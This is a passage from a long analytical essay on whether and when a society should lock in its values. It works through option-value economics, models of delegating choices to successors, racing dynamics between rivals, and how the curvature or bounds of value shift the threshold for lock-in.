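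The threshold for deliberate lock-in falls if the process that fixes values also makes them worse. If half the societies with good values lost them while getting stuck, the threshold would fall to about 0.07. It would return to 0.20 if society could prevent unplanned lock-in without fixing its values in some other way.

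## Waiting in order to choose later

A society that leaves its values open today can still lock them in later, when it may know more. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving forests and factories. They call the gain from keeping a decision open "option value".

### Where option value comes from

The idea of waiting in order to choose later goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher restates their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what each use is worth.

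Suppose, for illustration, that developed land will be worth 6 in the second period, while preserved land is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Preservation is worth 5 on average, so development looks better. But an owner who has waited can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 10 and develop it otherwise, which gives an average of 8. The option value is the difference between 8 and 6:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

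Here E means the expected value. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns the facts is free to ignore them. In the example, the owner should develop immediately only if that earns at least 2 more in the first period. These results hold even if the owner does not dislike risk.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

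*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected $386, even though the firm loses the first year's sale. The firm should therefore wait, unless it has to build now or never, in which case it should build now. Dixit and Pindyck use a version of this example with larger numbers in their 1994 book.

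Fisher shows that the land and factory models are formally equivalent. In both, waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something and can still choose afterwards. Pindyck points out that a competitor can take away the later choice by entering a market with room for only one firm. In his example, building immediately is worth $300, and waiting is worth $386 if no competitor enters. Building immediately is therefore better if the chance of entry within the year is more than about 22%, because 78% of $386 is about $300.

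The case for waiting is also weaker when people choose how much to invest instead of investing all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

An option's expected value already includes its option value, so adding option value separately would count it twice. *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 1995) proves that the action with the highest expected utility also falls least short, on average, of the best action for each outcome. It also finds that the action that copes best with new information isn't always the one with the highest expected utility.

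### The threshold when a later choice is possible

Let *r* be the chance that the choice is still open at some later date and in trustworthy hands. (This is not the rate of nullifying events in Tarsney's model.) Let *a* be the chance that the people in charge then choose near-optimal values. If every failure is worth 0, waiting is worth *ra* and locking in now is worth *p*, so lock-in wins when:

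*p* > *ra*

This is the static rule *p* > *q*, with *q* split into two parts. The formula and its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.3. If *r* is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.40 and the society should wait. If *r* is 0.3, waiting is worth 0.24 and the society should lock in its values now, even though later people would be more than twice as likely to choose well. The two options are equally good when *r* is 0.375. Two people could therefore agree about how much there is to learn and still disagree about lock-in, because one of them has a lower estimate of *r*.

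The prospect of learning doesn't always justify waiting. A society whose *p* is above *r* should lock in now even if later people were certain to choose correctly (*a* = 1). If nobody will learn anything, *a* equals *p*, and the society should also lock in now if waiting carries any risk of losing the choice.

So far, a mistaken lock-in is permanent. Suppose instead that later people undo it with chance *k*, the reversal chance, and then make an equally informed choice, which is right with chance *a*. Locking in now is then worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*ka*, and lock-in wins when:

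*p* > *a*(*r* − *k*)/(1 − *ka*)

With *r* at 0.5 and *k* at 0.2, the threshold is 0.24/0.84, or 0.286, so lock-in is now the better choice when *p* is 0.3. The table gives the threshold for other values, with *a* at 0.8.

| Chance the choice stays open (*r*) | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

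When *k* is as high as *r*, the threshold is zero. A society then loses nothing by trying out its present values, because if they turn out to be wrong, it still has as good a chance of making an informed choice as if it had waited.

The formula favours lock-in by assuming that people can undo only the early mistake. If they could undo a later mistake, or a takeover that ended the waiting, just as easily, *k* would cancel out and the threshold would return to *ra*, or 0.40. Reversibility therefore favours early lock-in only if a society's own mistakes are easier to undo than the other things that can go wrong. This seems doubtful for the strongest kinds of lock-in, since an AGI that enforces a constitution indefinitely would also keep *k* close to zero.

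The formula also assumes that people can tell good lock-ins from bad ones. If they reopened both equally often and then chose afresh, the threshold would be *a*(*r* − *k*)/(1 − *k*). With the same numbers, the threshold is exactly 0.30, so a society with *p* = 0.3 would have no reason to prefer either course.

### How long the choice stays open

A society that waits can lose its choice in two ways. Its own values may erode, so that the people in charge are no longer ones it would trust with the decision, or a rival may lock in other values first. If these happen at yearly rates δ and *h*, the chance that the choice survives *T* years is:

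*r* = e^(−(δ + *h*)*T*)

At a combined 1% a year, *r* is about 0.5 after 70 years. With *p* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.8, waiting is better than immediate lock-in if the society will be ready to choose within 98 years. At 2% a year, the limit is 49 years.

But people learn gradually, so a society also has to decide when to stop waiting. It should wait as long as *a* grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk of losing the choice. Suppose *a* starts at 0.3, the same as *p*, and each year of study closes 3% of the remaining gap between *a* and a ceiling of 0.9.

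| Combined yearly risk (δ + *h*) | Best delay | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 years | 0.49 |
| 2% | 17 years | 0.38 |
| 3% | 10 years | 0.34 |
| 5% | 2 years | 0.30 |
| 6% or more | none | 0.30 |

The first year of study raises *a* by 0.018, which is 6% of 0.3, so any delay is a mistake once the yearly risk reaches 6%.

The risk could plausibly be that high. *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk*, a post on the EA Forum, says that many people assume decisions about AI's values can wait until someone has solved the problem of controlling AI. It warns that a group of humans might lock in their own values before an AI takeover becomes the main danger. It also reports that forecasts often put most of the extinction risk from AI within two to ten years. A 50% chance of losing the choice within ten years is about 7% a year.

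A society that faces the same yearly risk forever should lock in its values now, but waiting may be better if the danger is temporary. If the danger ended after ten years, the society could go on studying safely until *a* was close to 0.9. Waiting would then be worth about 0.45, compared with 0.3 for immediate lock-in.

### How fear of a rival can confirm itself

Unlike erosion, the rival's rate, *h*, depends on what the rivals expect of each other. Suppose two groups each give their own values a *p* of 0.3 and consider the other's values worthless. If both wait, erosion leaves an *r* of 0.5, and each expects 0.40 from an informed choice later. If one locks in while the other waits, the first expects 0.30 and the second gets nothing. If both try at once, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 0.15.

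Each group does best by waiting if the other waits, and by acting if the other acts. Acting becomes the better choice when a group thinks the other is more than 40% likely to act. Even a group that would much rather wait may act because it doubts that its rival trusts it, and its preparations then give the rival a good reason to act too. Both end up with 0.15 instead of the 0.40 they would have had if both had waited, and each can point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to worry.

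More rivals make the pressure to act first worse. With five rivals instead of one, a group should act first if it thinks each of them is more than about 10% likely to act.

The calculation also depends heavily on how bad a group thinks its rival's values are. If a rival's lock-in would be worth 0.2 instead of 0, the tipping point rises from a 40% chance that the rival will act to a 67% chance. If it would be worth 0.3, the same as the group's own, the group has no reason to race. If it would be worth −0.5, the tipping point falls to 20%.

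People who think their own values are probably wrong should find it easier to wait, unless they have a specific reason to think a rival's values are much worse. An enforceable agreement could also remove the reason to race to lock in values first.

### When later people have more power

Later people may also be able to do things that present people can't. In *Modelling vantage points*, Jaime Sevilla uses "vantage point" to mean a future time to which we could defer a decision. In his model, the case for deferring depends on what people will have learned by then, whether they will share our values and how able they will be to bring about each outcome. He calls this last factor option value, but Arrow and Fisher use that term differently.

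Sevilla proves that expected learning favours waiting and that possible disagreement about values favours acting now. He also proves that, other things being equal, it is better to decide when the option value is higher. After testing combinations of these factors by computer, however, he conjectures an exception. If we expect an outcome to be worse than the alternative, and later people might pursue it anyway, their greater ability to achieve it is a reason to act now.

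An invented example shows why. Suppose a society can either try to settle other galaxies or permanently rule this out, and ruling it out is worth 0. An attempt would have a 20% chance of success today and a 90% chance later. There is an 80% chance that later people will share the society's values, and little chance that anyone will learn anything relevant.

If successful settlement is worth 0.5, trying now is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, while waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. If successful settlement is worth −0.5, ruling it out now is worth 0. Waiting leaves a 20% chance that people with different values will try it, an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09. The expected loss would be only 0.02 if later people were no more capable than people today.

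Sevilla doubts that his model's conclusions are very useful in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that people will get better at making decisions, which would raise *a*. It also leaves out the chance that a decision will be reversed, which can change the answer on its own.

### The objection that the option disappears when people need it

Some people argue that preventing human extinction is worthwhile even if the future may be bad, because later generations will know more and could still decide to end civilisation. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that people in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the motivation to do so. If they had both, it is hard to see how things would have become so terrible.

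The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue that only relatively good futures contain option value. Future people would give up settling space for moral reasons only if they were fairly unselfish and had fairly good values. But such people would probably settle space fairly well anyway, so the option would add little. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would.

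The objection applies to lock-in too, because *r* is the chance that the choice stays in trustworthy hands, and losing it may be much worse than 0. With *r* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.8, waiting is worth 0.40 if every failure is worth 0. If losing the choice is worth −0.5, waiting is worth only 0.15, and a *p* of 0.3 favours lock-in. But as in the static model, terrible outcomes don't favour lock-in if a mistaken lock-in would be just as bad.

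So waiting protects poorly against the worst outcomes. This doesn't show that locking in protects better, but it does affect what a society should do while it waits. If losing the choice is worth −0.5 and other failures are worth 0, raising *r* by 0.01 adds 0.013 to the value of waiting, while raising *a* by 0.01 adds only 0.005. Keeping the decision in good hands would then be worth more than an equal improvement in how well people study the question. The post likewise recommends spending some resources now on preventing the worst outcomes, rather than relying on future people to do it.

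Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the post also quotes, adds that if people spread through space before they have finished reflecting, the distances between them could make it hard to act together on what they learn. They might then lose the choice fairly suddenly, even if everyone still had good intentions.

One commenter replied that the title is too broad, since the argument is about preventing extinction but readers might take it as a case against option value in general. Lukas Gloor, another writer quoted in the post, thinks people often exaggerate the argument from option value. He says that our descendants might discover considerations that change which dangers seem most serious, and that even a careful and compassionate society might have some harm left to prevent. He concludes that option value makes reducing extinction risk quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so.

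Other commenters thought the objection should go further. One pointed out that keeping options open also keeps open the option of losing control, and called this "option disvalue". *A model of value drift*, the summary of the thesis on delegation, uses the same term. Another argued that option value works best when the person who keeps an option open will also be the one to use it. Humanity might reflect carefully and still endorse cruel punishments, or accept enormous suffering for the sake of some greater good. The commenter compared this to machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips. It wouldn't reassure anyone else if the machines first paused to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

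This last point seems right, and it means that *r* depends on who calculates it. A majority that expects to stay in power may give the future an *r* of 0.7, while a minority that distrusts the majority may give it 0.2. With *a* at 0.8, the majority would need a *p* above 0.56 to prefer lock-in, and the minority would need only a *p* above 0.16. So the people with the most reason to lock in their values early may also be the least able to do so.

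### How much freedom to leave successors

The models so far let a society bind its successors completely or not at all. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study the choices in between. In their model, a person decides today how much freedom to leave their future self. The future self will know more about what they need, but will also be tempted to spend too much. If *c* is spending and *s* is saving, the two selves value them as follows:

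- Present self: θU(*c*) + W(*s*)
- Future self: θU(*c*) + βW(*s*)

U and W measure the benefits of spending and saving. θ measures how urgent spending turns out to be, which only the future self will learn. β is below 1 when the future self is tempted, and a lower β means a stronger temptation.

In the simplest case, θ is either low or high. Amador and colleagues prove that the present self should remove all choice if β is below the ratio of the low value to the high one, and should leave some choice if β is above it. For example, if θ will be 0.8 or 1.2, the threshold is 0.67. If θ will be 0.5 or 1.5, the future self has more to find out, and the threshold falls to 0.33. With a β of 0.5, the present self should therefore leave some choice in the second case but none in the first. More generally, it should leave more choice when its successors will learn more or are less biased.

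When θ can take any value within a range, the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, and a stronger temptation raises the minimum. Some of the future self's demands are so extreme that the present self would reject them whatever the value of θ. Allowing these has no benefit, and the best limit is slightly tighter than one that rules out only these demands. Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to constitutions. If a government learns how valuable public services are but always wants to spend too much on them, citizens should cap its spending, and under fairly broad conditions a cap is all they need.

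A society that wanted to limit its successors' values in this way would have to judge which choices no future discovery could justify, which is much harder than setting a savings rule. Supporters of the Corwin Amendment presumably thought that no discovery could justify the federal abolition of slavery. The model also assumes that the two selves agree about what θ means, but later people may disagree with us about what counts as a discovery and what as a bias.

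More recently, *Random Cap* (Jia 2026) examines what rule present people should set when they know less about the circumstances their successors will face. Jia starts with a case in which the successor's preferred action is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rule-setter would always prefer something 0.1 lower. The best rule lets the successor choose freely up to 0.8. If the difference were 0.2, the cap would fall to 0.6. Jia then proves that when the rule-setter knows only the average of the successor's preferred actions, drawing the cap at random gives the best protection against the worst case. A larger difference still lowers the caps, and a higher average raises them.

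Over millions of years, people may not know even the average of the circumstances their successors will face. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the rule-setter knows only the range of possible circumstances and wants to minimise the worst-case loss. If the rule can't involve chance, successors should have full freedom when their bias is at most half the range and none when it is larger, and a compromise between the two doesn't help.

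Rules that involve chance do better. He and colleagues prove that the best one has a fixed default and, in some draws, also allows an interval of alternatives well above it, with randomly chosen limits. When the bias is exactly half the range, this rule reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. Successors can keep the default or make a large change, but they can't make a small one, because biased successors would then move a little in their preferred direction even when nothing called for it.

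A rule like this could help limit gradual drift. But He and colleagues model a single decision, and a series of successors could still end up far from the original values after several large changes.

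## How the curvature of value moves the threshold

The static model assumed that groups putting a fifth of all resources to ideal use produced a fifth of the possible value. Many people would reject that assumption. Some think a modest, happy civilisation already achieves most of what matters, so further growth adds little. Others may think a civilisation achieves little until it is nearly complete. People with these different views can assign the same probabilities to every outcome and still reach opposite conclusions about lock-in.

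A function that economists often use represents such attitudes with a single number, the curvature γ:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ), for γ below 1

Here *x* is the share of available resources that people put to ideal use, and *u* is its value. If γ is zero, value is linear and doubling *x* doubles the value. If γ is positive, value is concave, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. With γ at 0.5, for example, a quarter of the resources produce half the value. If γ is negative, value is convex and each extra unit adds more. With γ at −1, half the resources produce only a quarter of the value. The application to lock-in and the numbers without a named source are illustrative.

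### Counting caution only once

Applying this function to scores on the value scale would be a mistake, because gambles define those scores. Suppose lock-in would secure a future that scores 0.3, while an open future has a 40% chance of being the best feasible one and otherwise ends in extinction. The open future is then better by definition. Taking the square root would raise lock-in's score to 0.55 and make it look better, which contradicts the judgement that produced the 0.3.

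Curvature should instead apply to something people can measure without asking about gambles, such as resources, the number of happy lives or the share of time when good values prevail.

Some philosophers would allow a further kind of caution. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe two ways of understanding expected value. On the first, how much better one outcome is than another is a fact independent of anyone's attitude to gambles. Someone could then know that one future is exactly twice as good as another and still be cautious about gambles over value itself. On the second, "how much better" only has a clear meaning once it is defined by gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill define their scale by gambles, so it does not allow this further caution.

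### When lock-in is the safe choice

Suppose lock-in guarantees a decent outcome, in which people put a share *s* of all resources to ideal use. An open future has a chance *q* of reaching 1 and otherwise ends at 0. Lock-in is worth *s*^(1−γ) and the open future is worth *q*, so lock-in wins when:

*s* > *q*^(1/(1−γ))

The right-hand side is the open future's certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that is as good as the gamble. The table gives it for *q* = 0.2.

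| Curvature (γ) | Value of *x* | Share that lock-in must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (convex) | *x*² | 0.447 |
| 0 (linear) | *x* | 0.2 |
| 0.5 (concave) | √*x* | 0.04 |
| 0.8 (strongly concave) | *x*^0.2 | 0.00032 |

A regime that guaranteed good use of a tenth of all resources would be worse than the open future if value were linear in resources, but clearly better if value followed a square-root curve. With γ at 0.8, guaranteeing good use of about a three-thousandth of all resources would be enough.

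The smallest of these numbers depends heavily on the assumption that a failed open future achieves nothing. If a failure still left 1% of resources in ideal use, the required share would rise only from 0.2 to 0.208 for a linear view. With γ at 0.8, it would rise more than a hundredfold, from 0.00032 to 0.037. For people with strongly concave values, what a failed open future would leave behind therefore matters much more than how good a successful one would be.

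Caution can also apply to probabilities instead of outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas discuss the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. If value is linear but someone treats a chance of *q* as if it were *q*², a 20% chance of everything is as good as a guaranteed 4%, the same answer the square-root curve gives. Someone who used both would accept a guaranteed 0.16% instead of that 20% chance, so they would need a separate reason for each.

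### When lock-in is the gamble

Lock-in is rarely this safe, because the values may be wrong. Suppose that near-optimal values prevail for the whole future with probability *p* if society locks in its values, and otherwise never prevail. In an open society, they prevail for a fairly predictable share of a long enough future, *L*, which is *c*/(*c* + δ) in the two-state model. The open future is now the safer option. If *x* is the share of time under good values, lock-in wins when:

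*p* > *L*^(1−γ)

When *L* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 if value is linear, about 0.45 with a square-root curve, and 0.72 with γ at 0.8. With γ at −1, it falls to 0.04, because a fifth of the time under good values is then worth very little compared with complete success.

For this to happen, the curve has to apply to the future as a whole. Applying it to each year separately and then adding up the years would still make every year worth either 1 or 0, and the threshold would stay at 0.2. Someone who thinks that happiness matters as much in the millionth year as in the first should probably value each year separately. The whole-future curve suits someone who thinks a civilisation can accomplish most of what matters in a limited time and that later centuries mainly repeat it.

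The good and bad periods also take time to average out. At the earlier rates of 0.1% for correction and 0.4% for erosion, a full cycle takes 1,250 years on average. With a square-root curve, the threshold would be about 0.33 for a future lasting a few decades and about 0.44 for one lasting 10,000 years.

Dividing up space can have the same effect as taking turns over time. In one version of the static model, the open future had a 10% chance of complete success, and failure still left a fifth of the resources with groups that used them ideally. With linear value, lock-in then needed a *p* above 0.28. With a square-root curve, that fifth is worth 0.45 and the threshold rises to 0.50. People with concave values may also like power-sharing deals, because they value a guaranteed fifth of the resources more than a one-in-five chance of getting everything.

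Concavity therefore favours whichever option is safer, so it supports locking in a modest constitution that almost everyone expects to work tolerably well but counts against locking in an ambitious ideology that might be completely wrong. An appeal to caution can support or oppose lock-in only once someone has specified which course is more likely to end very badly.

### If value is proportional to resources

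The plausible amount of curvature depends partly on how much value a larger civilisation can add. On a linear view, each region of space adds value independently of what happens elsewhere, so a civilisation that is twice as large and equally good throughout is twice as valuable. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the usual example.

On such views, achieving most of the feasible value requires enormous scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that future civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If nobody used the others well, an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing that society would then be worse than keeping the future open with any chance above one in 20 billion of an ideal society in all those galaxies, even if the only other outcome were extinction. A square-root curve would raise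 the break-even chance only to about one in 140,000.

On a linear view, scale isn't enough, because people could still put the resources to mediocre use. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to produce far more value per unit of resources than almost any others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect Russell was exaggerating, but note that more complex minds might have experiences far better than any of ours.

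In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi are more doubtful and remain agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as good as almost all other likely uses. They point out that sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and that pleasure may work similarly. They also ask readers to compare ten years as good as the best moments of their lives with a gamble that gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years with no net wellbeing. Most people probably wouldn't take the gamble. But human preferences may be a poor guide here, since people didn't evolve to experience the greatest possible wellbeing.

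This matters for lock-in because a regime could control every galaxy and still achieve almost nothing on a linear view. If it used all its resources at a thousandth of the best possible efficiency, *x* would be 0.001, and an open future with even a 1% chance of complete success would be better. On a concave view, a large quantity of something mediocre can make up for its low quality. With γ at 0.8, the same regime would be worth 0.25, so the open future would need more than a 25% chance of complete success to be better.

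Moorhouse and MacAskill consider convex views very implausible, because such views imply that a high risk of extinction is worth taking for the chance to settle space slightly faster. Larger civilisations might still produce disproportionately more in practice, through specialisation and trade, but Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that this effect stops at the largest scales.

Linear views could also have diminishing returns in practice. If a civilisation decided its main goal was to find a way to create infinite value, it would try the most promising methods first, so later resources would add less. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this possibility but expect the goal would still be very specific and easy to miss.

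### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Many people's intuitions are far from linear. MacAskill and Assadi write that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no possible future is good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction over a guaranteed happy and peaceful society on and around Earth. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If that society makes ideal use of one of them, its *x* is 10⁻²², and γ has to be above 0.86 for its value to exceed 0.001 and about 0.986 for its value to be half the best feasible value. A square-root curve, which moved the earlier thresholds a long way, would give it a value of only 10⁻¹¹.

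A ceiling on value expresses the intuition more naturally, because a good enough future comes close to the ceiling and a larger one can add little. But the result depends on what the ceiling applies to.

If the curvature applies to the value of the whole universe, it may make almost no difference in practice. The universe could contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, in which case humanity would add only a tiny amount to the total, and even a strongly curved line is nearly straight over such a small range.

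The threshold moves quickly toward the linear answer as the amount of good elsewhere in the universe grows. With a square-root curve and a *q* of 0.2, safe lock-in had to guarantee a share of 0.04. If the curve instead applies to the universe's total, and the rest of the universe already contains as much good as humanity could ever create, the required share rises to 0.17. If the rest contains a hundred times as much, the required share is 0.1996, almost exactly the linear answer of 0.2. When lock-in is the gamble, the threshold for *p* falls from 0.45 to 0.23 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

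Mathematical results support the same conclusion for several other theories. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) study theories on which the value of a world isn't the sum of what each life contributes. One is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average wellbeing. In one of their examples, ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1, and we could either raise everyone to 2 or create many new people at 1.5. On the average view, the first option is better however many people we could create, because the second can't raise the average above 1.5.

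A "background population" that exists whatever we do can reverse this. Suppose there are also 10¹⁵ other beings, with an average wellbeing of 0. Raising the ten billion people to 2 brings the overall average to 0.00002, while creating a trillion people at 1.5 brings it to about 0.0015. Creating the new people is now better on the average view, as it is on a view that adds up wellbeing.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that, with a large enough background population, average utilitarianism agrees with a view on which each extra life is good if its wellbeing exceeds the background average. They prove the same for theories on which extra lives have diminishing value. They argue that the real background population is at least substantially larger than the present human population, because it includes past animals.

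But how large the background must be depends on the choice. They cite an estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support 10³² century-long lives. Past life on Earth is probably too small a background for choices on that scale, so the argument for linearity in decisions about space depends on there being many aliens. People who doubt that aliens exist have more reason to take the curvature seriously.

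That dependence on aliens is itself an objection. Beckstead and Thomas find it strange that the importance of helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could become trivial because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. A society deciding whether to lock in its values would face the same problem, because it might first have to estimate how well distant civilisations are doing, even if it could never affect them or hear from them.

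### A ceiling on humanity's contribution

To avoid this, the ceiling could apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, with value depending on what happens inside the bubble, however many other bubbles there are. The ceiling also has to be low enough for humanity to get close to it. With a very high ceiling, value would still be nearly linear across everything humanity could achieve.

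A view of this kind also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. It can apply the curve to each separately and then add the results, or it can subtract bad from good first and apply the curve to what is left. As an illustration, let *v*(*x*) be *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which has a ceiling of 1 and a floor of −1. Suppose one plan produces 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another produces 5 units of good and no bad:

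| Way of counting | 10 good and 1 bad | 5 good and no bad |
|---|---|---|
| Separately: *v*(good) + *v*(−bad) | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Jointly: *v*(good − bad) | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Separate counting prefers the smaller, cleaner plan, and joint counting prefers the larger one.

The difference becomes extreme at large scales. Let one unit be an ideal society around one star, with a value of 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation spread over 10²² stars that devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things. The good things are worth almost 1, the maximum, but the bad things amount to one star system's worth and subtract 0.5. One part in 10²² is therefore enough to stop the future from being mostly great. The same fraction of the world's present wealth of $400 trillion is about four millionths of a cent.

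Whether good and bad are counted separately or jointly can decide the choice about lock-in. Suppose an open future would bring good lives to nearly all of the 10²² star systems, but cruel rulers would control one in a billion. On separate counting, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad almost −1, so the open future is about as good as extinction. Locking in a small, happy society around one star, with no cruelty, would be much better, at 0.5. On joint counting, the open future would be worth almost 1, much more than the locked-in society. Both ways of counting have the same upper limit and agree about every future that contains only good things.

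Separate counting favours lock-in here only because this lock-in prevents all cruelty. A regime that allowed cruelty in one star system in a billion would score no better than the open future. On this view, a society should ask which course is more likely to eliminate serious suffering completely, and the size of the successful future matters very little.

### Problems with ceilings

Joint counting has the odd implication that one small utopia can rescue a future otherwise no better than extinction. It also shares a problem with separate counting, since both must account for very bad futures and neither works well with or without a lower limit on value.

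If badness has a floor and the world is already near it, a separate-counting view would justify an almost unlimited amount of extra suffering in exchange for a little happiness. A joint-counting view would justify a 50/50 gamble between adding vast further suffering and producing just enough happiness to offset the existing suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill find both results implausible.

If badness has no floor, the risk of the worst feasible future can decide the choice about lock-in almost by itself, as in the static model. MacAskill and Assadi add that any chance of that future above about one in 10²² would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. (Moorhouse and MacAskill note that this might not follow if aliens would otherwise settle our part of space and do something worse.)

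A ceiling on the value of humanity's contribution can also favor a plan that is worse for the universe as a whole. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 2, with equal probability. One plan adds 4 in either case, so the universe ends up at 4 or 6. Another adds 6.1 if the rest is worth 0 and 2.1 if it is worth 2, so the universe ends up at 6.1 or 4.1. The second plan is better for the universe, since it gives an even chance of 4.1 or 6.1 instead of 4 or 6. But if we apply *x*/(1 + *x*) to humanity's contribution alone, the first plan scores 0.80 and the second only 0.77, because the first plan's contribution is steadier. Ranking the first plan higher violates stochastic dominance.

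Rejecting ceilings altogether also leads to a problem. In Beckstead and Thomas's main example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then offers further exchanges, as many as the person likes, each multiplying the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them, the person has a less than one in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginably long life.

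Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three unattractive results. A "timid" theory sometimes rules out a slightly greater risk, however large the gain. A "reckless" theory recommends giving up any guaranteed good for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. The third result is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Maximising expected value is timid if value has a ceiling and reckless if it doesn't.

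A reckless society could give up a guaranteed, wonderful constitution for a tiny chance of something vast enough. A timid society might refuse to keep the future open even if doing so added almost no risk and could make the future better than anything its constitution allowed. The number of reachable stars limits how extreme these choices can be, but a factor of 10²² is large enough to allow both mistakes.

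Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that intuitions against giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a much greater one can't be defended as a general rule. Ceilings on value have so many problems that it would be unwise to rely on them completely, but most people would find it very hard to give up a guaranteed utopia for a one in a billion chance of a larger one. It seems reasonable to remain uncertain.

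### Comparing stakes across moral views

Someone who is uncertain between linear and bounded views and wants to average across them also has to decide how to compare their scales. Each view determines how good one future is compared with another, but neither determines how much its own best future is worth on the other view's scale.

Suppose lock-in would guarantee a happy, peaceful society around one star. This outcome is worth 0.8 on a bounded view and almost 0 on a linear view. An open future has a 20% chance of being the best feasible one and otherwise ends in extinction, so its expected value is 0.2 on both views. Suppose also that someone gives each view a credence of 50%.

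If the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on both views, lock-in is better, averaging 0.4 to the open future's 0.2. If the gap is ten times as large on the linear view, the open future is better. Measured in the bounded view's units, lock-in still averages about 0.4, because it has almost no value on the linear view, while the open future averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1. The better option switches when the linear view's gap is three times as large as the bounded view's. The credences, the probabilities and the way each view compares futures are the same throughout.

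Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the gaps shouldn't be treated as equal just because both run from 0 to 1, which is an accident of notation. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. This made the best feasible future far better on a linear view, but hardly changed its value on a view with a low ceiling. Keeping the gaps equal would have meant making each happy life count for less than a billionth as much as before on the linear view, which seems absurd when the only change was that the universe turned out to be larger.

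One alternative is to scale the views so that value varies by the same amount on each, across all the outcomes that might occur. Another is to find specific comparisons on which two views agree. For example, a linear view and a view with a ceiling but no floor may agree about how bad each extra case of suffering is. The second view may also agree with a fully bounded view about how much better the ceiling is than extinction. Together, these comparisons put all three views on one scale. Under both methods, the gap in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view.

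Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans to show how much the method matters. The safety-focused plan has a 90% chance of the happy, peaceful society, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They again give equal credence to three views: one linear, one fully bounded, and one bounded only above, on which the worst feasible future scores −10,000.

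When the gap in value between extinction and the best future is the same for each view, the safety-focused plan wins overwhelmingly. If we count a near-best future as 1 and dystopia as the worst feasible future, it averages about 0.53 and the upside-focused plan about −333. Nearly all of the difference comes from the one view that has no floor. When Moorhouse and MacAskill equalise the variation in value instead, the safety-focused plan is only slightly ahead. When they build a scale from points of agreement, the upside-focused plan wins. On the same simplified scores, it averages about 1,667 and the safety-focused plan about 167, because matching the two views on suffering makes the linear view's best future worth 10,000 times as much as the ceiling.

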